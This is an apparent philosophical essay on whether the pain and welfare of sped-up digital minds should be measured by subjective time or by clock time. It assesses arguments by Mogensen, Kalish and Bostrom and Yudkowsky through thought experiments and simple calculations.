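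Shulman and Bostrom also expect hardware costs to rise roughly in proportion to speed until the technology nears its limits. A digital mind could therefore gain extra years of subjective life by renting more processors. The same processors could instead run additional minds, with the same total subjective time. They point out that speed matters most to people who think morality is about benefiting those who already exist, because speeding up an existing mind gives the extra years to that mind rather than to new ones.

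The world's 8 billion or so people have about 8 billion person-years of experience every year. By the principle, 8,000 emulations at k = 1,000,000 would have the same amount. If all of them were in constant pain, they would suffer as much in a year as if everybody on Earth were in constant pain. Philosophers who worry about digital suffering have argued on similar grounds that fairly few fast minds could have more experiences of suffering than all living creatures combined. If suffering is measured by the clock, however, the 8,000 emulations would suffer only as much as 8,000 people in constant pain.

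In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked experts to assume that the first digital mind, meaning a computer capable of experience, would be a machine-learning system and arrive by 2040. The experts then estimated how long after its arrival all digital minds together would match the welfare capacity of a thousand, a million, a billion or a trillion humans. In the essay *Why digital minds could be a big deal*, Saad reports that their answers suggest digital minds would overtake humanity in welfare capacity within five to ten years of the first one.

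Forecasts like these depend on unsettled moral questions. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that it is unclear whether welfare can legitimately be added up across individuals, or even roughly compared between humans and digital minds. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that counting the individuals is also difficult, because the same hardware and software may serve many roles at once. Speed is another source of disagreement, because an expert who expected most digital minds to be fast could reasonably give a much higher figure by counting subjective time than by counting clock time.

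### Racing thoughts

Mogensen makes the most detailed case against the claim that a pain is worse if it feels longer, when its intensity and its length by the clock stay the same. He grants that the claim is attractive, since how well someone's life goes seems to be a matter of how things are from that person's own perspective.

Some philosophers think that an intense pain is worse than an equally intense pleasure, equally long by the clock, is good. The claim that felt duration is what counts could explain why. Time tends to drag when people are in pain and fly when they are enjoying themselves, so the pain would feel longer than the pleasure.

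Mogensen objects that no theory of felt duration he knows of explains why felt duration should matter. A person's beliefs about duration don't seem to matter in themselves. Someone who has six minutes of pain but always believes it lasted five is no better off for the mistake.

Cognitivism, the view that time feels slow when a person thinks an unusual amount during an event, does little better. Suppose two people have the same one-minute cramp. One thinks about almost nothing, while the other thinks rapidly about holiday plans. The extra thoughts don't seem to make the cramp any worse. If the second person were thinking about how much worse the pain might get, the cramp might well hurt more, but Mogensen would count that as a change in the pain's intensity.

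One could object that describing pain in terms of nerve cells also makes it sound unimportant, yet nobody concludes that pain doesn't matter. Mogensen answers that cognitivism explains felt duration using things people know from their own experience, such as their thoughts. If felt duration seems unimportant even when described that way, we have less reason to suspect that the description left out whatever made it important.

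Mogensen's argument is convincing for frightened people and people on stimulants, but it does not refute Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Their principle concerns subjective time, not felt duration. Racing thoughts probably don't change subjective time, so the principle gives no extra weight to the second person's cramp. In an emulation at k = 1,000, the processes that produce the pain speed up along with the thoughts. Someone could accept everything Mogensen says about racing thoughts and still hold that this emulation has 1,000 times as much pain per clock second.

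### Counting frames of pain

On the quantum theory of felt duration, experience comes in frames, and an event feels longer if it spans more of them. Mogensen challenges the idea that a pain made of more frames is worse, though it may seem obvious. He replies that a mind with continuous experience, not divided into frames, seems possible too. To judge its pain by this standard, we would have to say how many frames the pain contained.

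- If the answer is none, its pain never counts at all.
- If every unbroken stretch counts as one frame, eight hours of agony are no worse than one second.
- If every instant counts as a frame, a second and an hour both contain infinitely many, and the count cannot tell them apart.

The number of frames therefore can't be the basic measure of how much pain there is. If more frames do make a pain worse, something else must explain why.

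Mogensen considers the possibility that faster frames reveal more detail. Suppose that badness rises with the square of intensity, and that a pain alternates between intensities of 2 and 8. A mind with fast frames feels both, for a badness of 4 + 64 = 68. A mind with slower frames might blur them into two moments at intensity 5, for 25 + 25 = 50. The pain is then 36% worse for the first mind. But a steady pain at intensity 5 would be equally bad for both, so this can't be a general reason to count frames. The assumption that slow frames average pain in this way is also a guess.

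He also considers gaps. Perhaps conscious moments, or percepts, are short bursts separated by periods of unconsciousness that nobody notices. If each percept lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y, a person in "constant" pain actually feels it for only x/(x + y) of the time. Packing the percepts more tightly would fill more of each second with pain. Once the gaps have disappeared, however, no more will fit, so the pain can become worse by a factor of at most

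(x + y) ÷ x = 1 + y/x

Nobody knows the values of x and y, or whether such gaps exist. If, for example, percepts lasted 10 milliseconds and the gaps normally lasted 40 milliseconds, the limit would be 1 + 40/10 = 5.

| Percepts per second | Length of each gap | Pain felt per clock second | Compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 ms | 0.2 s | 1 |
| 40 | 15 ms | 0.4 s | 2 |
| 80 | 2.5 ms | 0.8 s | 4 |
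| 100 | none | 1 s | 5 |

A fast mind's pain could be a million times worse than a person's in this way only if people were conscious for just a millionth of their waking lives.

The table also assumes that each percept stays the same length, though Mogensen knows of no reason why it should. In a uniform speed-up, each percept would get shorter. At k = 1,000, the emulation would have 20,000 percepts a second, each lasting 10 microseconds. They would still fill only 0.2 seconds of each clock second, so the pain would be no worse per clock second. As Mogensen says, this account measures pain by the clock, leaving out the gaps between percepts.

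Michael St. Jules suggested a way around the limit, which Kalish mentions in *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis written partly in reply to Mogensen. If each percept is an instant with no duration, any number of them can fit into a second, and we would have to add up the percepts instead of the time they fill. But this again makes the number of frames the basic measure, so it has the same trouble with continuous minds. Kalish also thinks instantaneous percepts are unlikely.

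### Simone's lives

Mogensen's main thought experiment concerns a woman called Simone. Tiny probes record all the activity in her nervous system from birth, down to the molecular level. After her death, people use the recordings to build a detailed simulation of her brain's activity and run it several times at different speeds. If Simone lived for 80 years, a run that takes 80 years has a k of 1, and a run that takes an hour has a k of about 700,000.

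If digital minds can be conscious, each run creates a new person who has all of Simone's experiences in the same order. None of these people can tell how fast they are running. Many people conclude that each life contains the same amount of good and bad feeling. If they are right, clock time can't be the right measure, because one of these lives lasts 80 years by the clock and another lasts an hour.

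Mogensen grants that if the lives are equally good, subjective duration is a plausible explanation. But he doubts that they are equally good, and he criticises two arguments that they are.

One argument for measuring pains and pleasures by subjective time is that a fast and a slow copy of the same life are indistinguishable from the inside, so they must be equally good or bad. To test this, we have to decide which moments to compare. If we match the copies by the clock, then after 30 minutes the fast one has lived 40 subjective years and the slow one is a newborn baby, so their experiences differ. If we match them by subjective age, their experiences are the same at every point, but matching them that way already assumes that subjective time is the right measure.

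A defender could say that two experiences are indistinguishable if there is any way to pair up their moments so that the subject could not tell the moments in each pair apart. In reply, Mogensen imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain for one second and then stops existing, and compares this with the same mind feeling the same pain for two seconds. We can pair each moment t of the shorter pain with the moment 2t of the longer one, so that 0.5 seconds goes with 1 second. The mind could not tell the moments in any pair apart, but the two-second pain is surely worse.

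The example defeats this argument, but it does not show that clock time is the right measure. Mogensen's two minds run at the same speed, so the one that suffers for two seconds also does twice as much processing. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle therefore also implies that its pain is twice as bad. To separate the two measures, we would have to stretch the one-second pain over two seconds by running the mind at half speed. It is much less obvious that this would make the pain worse, and the example gives no reason to think so.

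The other argument is that every run carries out the same computation. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman very tentatively make a claim of this kind, that running the same computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience. Mogensen rejects this argument too, because a model of computation that leaves out time can't show that time is irrelevant. He is right, although the conclusion could still be true.

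Simone's lives could also be equally good even if clock time is the right measure. This depends on the idle time between a chip's clock ticks. Suppose one of Simone's headaches takes a billion ticks to simulate and each tick sets off 0.2 nanoseconds of switching.

| Clock speed | Headache from start to finish | Total time spent switching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MHz | about 17 minutes | 0.2 s |
| 1 GHz | 1 s | 0.2 s |
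| 4 GHz | 0.25 s | 0.2 s |

If the copy has experiences only while the circuits are switching, it feels 0.2 seconds of pain by the clock in all three cases. Mogensen acknowledges in a note that the copies' experiences might not differ in clock time if consciousness has gaps. But the durations would match only for runs on similar hardware, not for chips with faster gates or analogue neuron circuits. A living brain going through the same headache could still be in pain for far longer by the clock.

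### The same events at twice the speed

Defenders of subjective time can also argue for it without appealing to computation. If two identical brains undergo the same physical events, but one runs twice as fast, then every spike, thought and wince in the slow brain has a counterpart in the fast one. It seems odd to say that the slow brain had twice as much pain when nothing happened in it that didn't also happen in the fast one.

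Mogensen could reply, much as he does about computation, that a list of events in order leaves out how long each one lasted, which is the point in dispute. The slow brain has the same events, but each lasts twice as long. The example illustrates the view well but does not prove it, and the view's defenders still need a reason to measure experience by what happens instead of by how long it takes.

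Kalish argues against measuring pain by the clock by comparing experience with other things in the brain. A brain running at half speed takes twice as long to process a given amount of hormone, but it doesn't process twice as much. Measuring pain by the clock is rather like saying that it does. It means recording the pain's intensity at regular intervals and adding up the results, so a pain that unfolds slowly gets more readings. Kalish thinks experience is more like water flowing through a pipe, which we measure by how much has passed rather than how long the pipe was full.

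The comparison shows that measuring pain by the clock is a choice, but other comparisons support measuring it that way. A person's radiation dose in a contaminated room depends on how long they stay, even if nothing else changes, and pain might work the same way. Kalish acknowledges a related problem, that a mental state might stay exactly the same for a longer or shorter time. Such a pain would involve no flow of events to measure.

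### Value for someone

Kalish's other argument concerns why pain matters in the first place. On what he calls the container view, morality is about how much pain and pleasure there is in the world, and minds are just where they are found, as buckets hold water. Adding up pain over clock time is then the natural method:

total = ∫ E(t) dt

Here E(t) is how good or bad the experience is at clock time t. On the subject view, pain matters because it is bad for somebody, so we should ask how much of that subject it happens to. Kalish proposes multiplying by the rate at which the subject's mind is running:

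total = ∫ E(t) T′(t) dt

T is subjective time, and T′ is how fast it passes relative to the clock. For an emulation, T′ is simply k.

Suppose that a headache has a constant badness of 5 per second.

| Headache | Clock time | Total by the clock | Total by Kalish's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, one minute | 60 s | 300 | 300 |
| Emulation at k = 1,000, one subjective minute | 0.06 s | 0.3 | 300 |
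| Emulation at k = 1,000, one clock minute | 60 s | 300 | 300,000 |

Kalish identifies the subject with the part of a person's thinking whose speed determines whether the world seems to move quickly or slowly. He reports that Mogensen responded by asking whether we are our thoughts or our feelings. If we are our feelings, speeding up our thoughts would not make a pain happen to more of us. This is a serious problem for the formula when thoughts and feelings run at different speeds. In an emulation, both run k times faster, so T′ is the same whichever is the subject.

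The question matters more for animals than for emulations. A honeybee may see several times faster than a person without feeling pain any faster, if it feels pain at all. T′, like k, has no exact value for a honeybee. Mogensen's doubts about felt duration are therefore a stronger objection to giving extra weight to a honeybee's pain than to an emulation's.

Even for emulations, the subject view doesn't settle whether pain should be measured by the clock. Someone could agree that pain is bad because it is bad for somebody, but point out that the subject was in pain for only 0.06 seconds. Kalish's formula also requires us to accept that a subject who thinks faster has more life in each second, which is close to what he set out to show. He calls his answer incomplete.

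### Why relativity does not settle it

A shorter argument against measuring pain by clock time relies on special relativity. Observers who move relative to one another disagree about how long an event lasts. If a pain has no single duration, the argument goes, its clock duration can't determine how bad it is.

The answer is to use proper time, the time measured by an ideal clock that travels with the person. For someone moving at a steady speed v, it is

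proper time = observer's time × √(1 − v²/c²)

At 99.5% of the speed of light, a traveller's watch runs at about a tenth of the rate of clocks on Earth, so a headache that lasts ten hours by Earth clocks lasts one hour by the watch. All observers can calculate the time on the traveller's watch, and they will get the same answer. Mogensen therefore takes the objective duration of a pain to be its proper time, which is the time measured by a clock travelling with the person in pain.

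A living traveller's brain keeps pace with their watch, so the two measures agree, but they differ for a fast emulation. Suppose an emulation runs at k = 1,000 on a spacecraft so fast that its clocks run 1,000 times slower than those on Earth. Observers on Earth who allowed for the travel time of light would find it thinking at an ordinary human speed. If it had a headache for 1,000 seconds of Earth time, its own clock would record one second, but it would experience 1,000 subjective seconds of pain. We can use relativity to relate these durations, but not to decide which one measures how bad the headache is.

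### What the clock would imply

The best remaining argument for subjective time comes from applying clock time to very fast and very slow minds. At k = 1,000,000, an emulation could go through a year of torture in about 31 seconds. This would be no worse than torturing a person for 31 seconds if measured by the clock, even though the victim would have lived through every day of that year. The torturer could then make the crime less serious by using a faster computer. Kalish says he could not accept half a second of agony stretched into a million subjective years to avoid one ordinary second of it.

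A critic might say that the victim only seems to have suffered for a year. Kalish tests this objection by comparing three players of an arcade game from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, in which a player lives an entire human life in a few minutes.

| Player | Clock time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | a few minutes | lives through decades at high speed |
| B | a few minutes | plays an ordinary game |
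| C | a few minutes | plays briefly, with false memories of having lived for decades |

If the average quality of the three players' experiences is the same, they have all had equal amounts of good and bad feeling by the clock. Yet A's game seems far more important than the others. Memory can't explain the difference, because A and C remember the same life when the game ends. Unlike C, A actually went through the events they both remember.

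Very slow minds are also a problem for measuring by the clock. If a conscious emulation ran one step a year, a minute's worth of brain activity could take 600,000 years. A headache lasting that long would, by the clock, be far worse than any headache a person has ever had.

If the clock is the right measure, running a happy mind at half speed would also give it twice as much happiness for the same energy, because an emulation on ordinary chips uses about the same energy per subjective second at any speed. Saad's essay cites calculations by Toby Newberry that 1% of the Sun's output could support about 10^30 digital people as energy-efficient as human brains, a figure Saad calls highly speculative. If each ran a thousand times more slowly, the same power could support a thousand times as many. By the clock, there would be a thousand times as much happiness, with no more thoughts, conversations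 or pleasures than before.

In the pain-relief case, if help for a suffering emulation is half an hour away, an engineer could slow the emulation from k = 1,000 to k = 0.001 while it waits. By the principle, this would reduce its suffering before help arrives from almost three weeks to about two seconds. If suffering is measured by the clock, the emulation would still suffer for half an hour.

These intuitions may be unreliable. When people imagine a year of torture in 31 seconds, they probably imagine it at their own speed, which makes it feel like a year. Mogensen could say that this causes the mistake. But the clock measure relies on imagination too, since 31 seconds of torture sounds short mainly because people picture how little could happen to them in that time.

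Mogensen's arguments succeed against felt duration as he defines it, and he also shows that neither indistinguishability nor identical computation proves that Simone's lives are equally good. But he does not show that clock time is the right measure for a mind whose processes all run faster, and the torture and arcade game examples are good reasons to doubt that it is. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle therefore seems more plausible than clock time for uniform speed-ups, though nobody has satisfactorily explained why it should be true.

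Even someone who thinks the principle is probably false might need to take it seriously. Both measures agree about ordinary people, so we can use a second of human pain as a common unit. Suppose that somebody gives the principle a 1% chance of being right and the clock a 99% chance. For a conscious emulation at k = 1,000,000, the expected badness of one clock second of equally intense pain is

0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1 ≈ 10,000

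times that of a second of human pain. Some people distrust calculations in which an unlikely possibility dominates the result, but anyone who rejects this one needs another way to act under uncertainty about the two measures.
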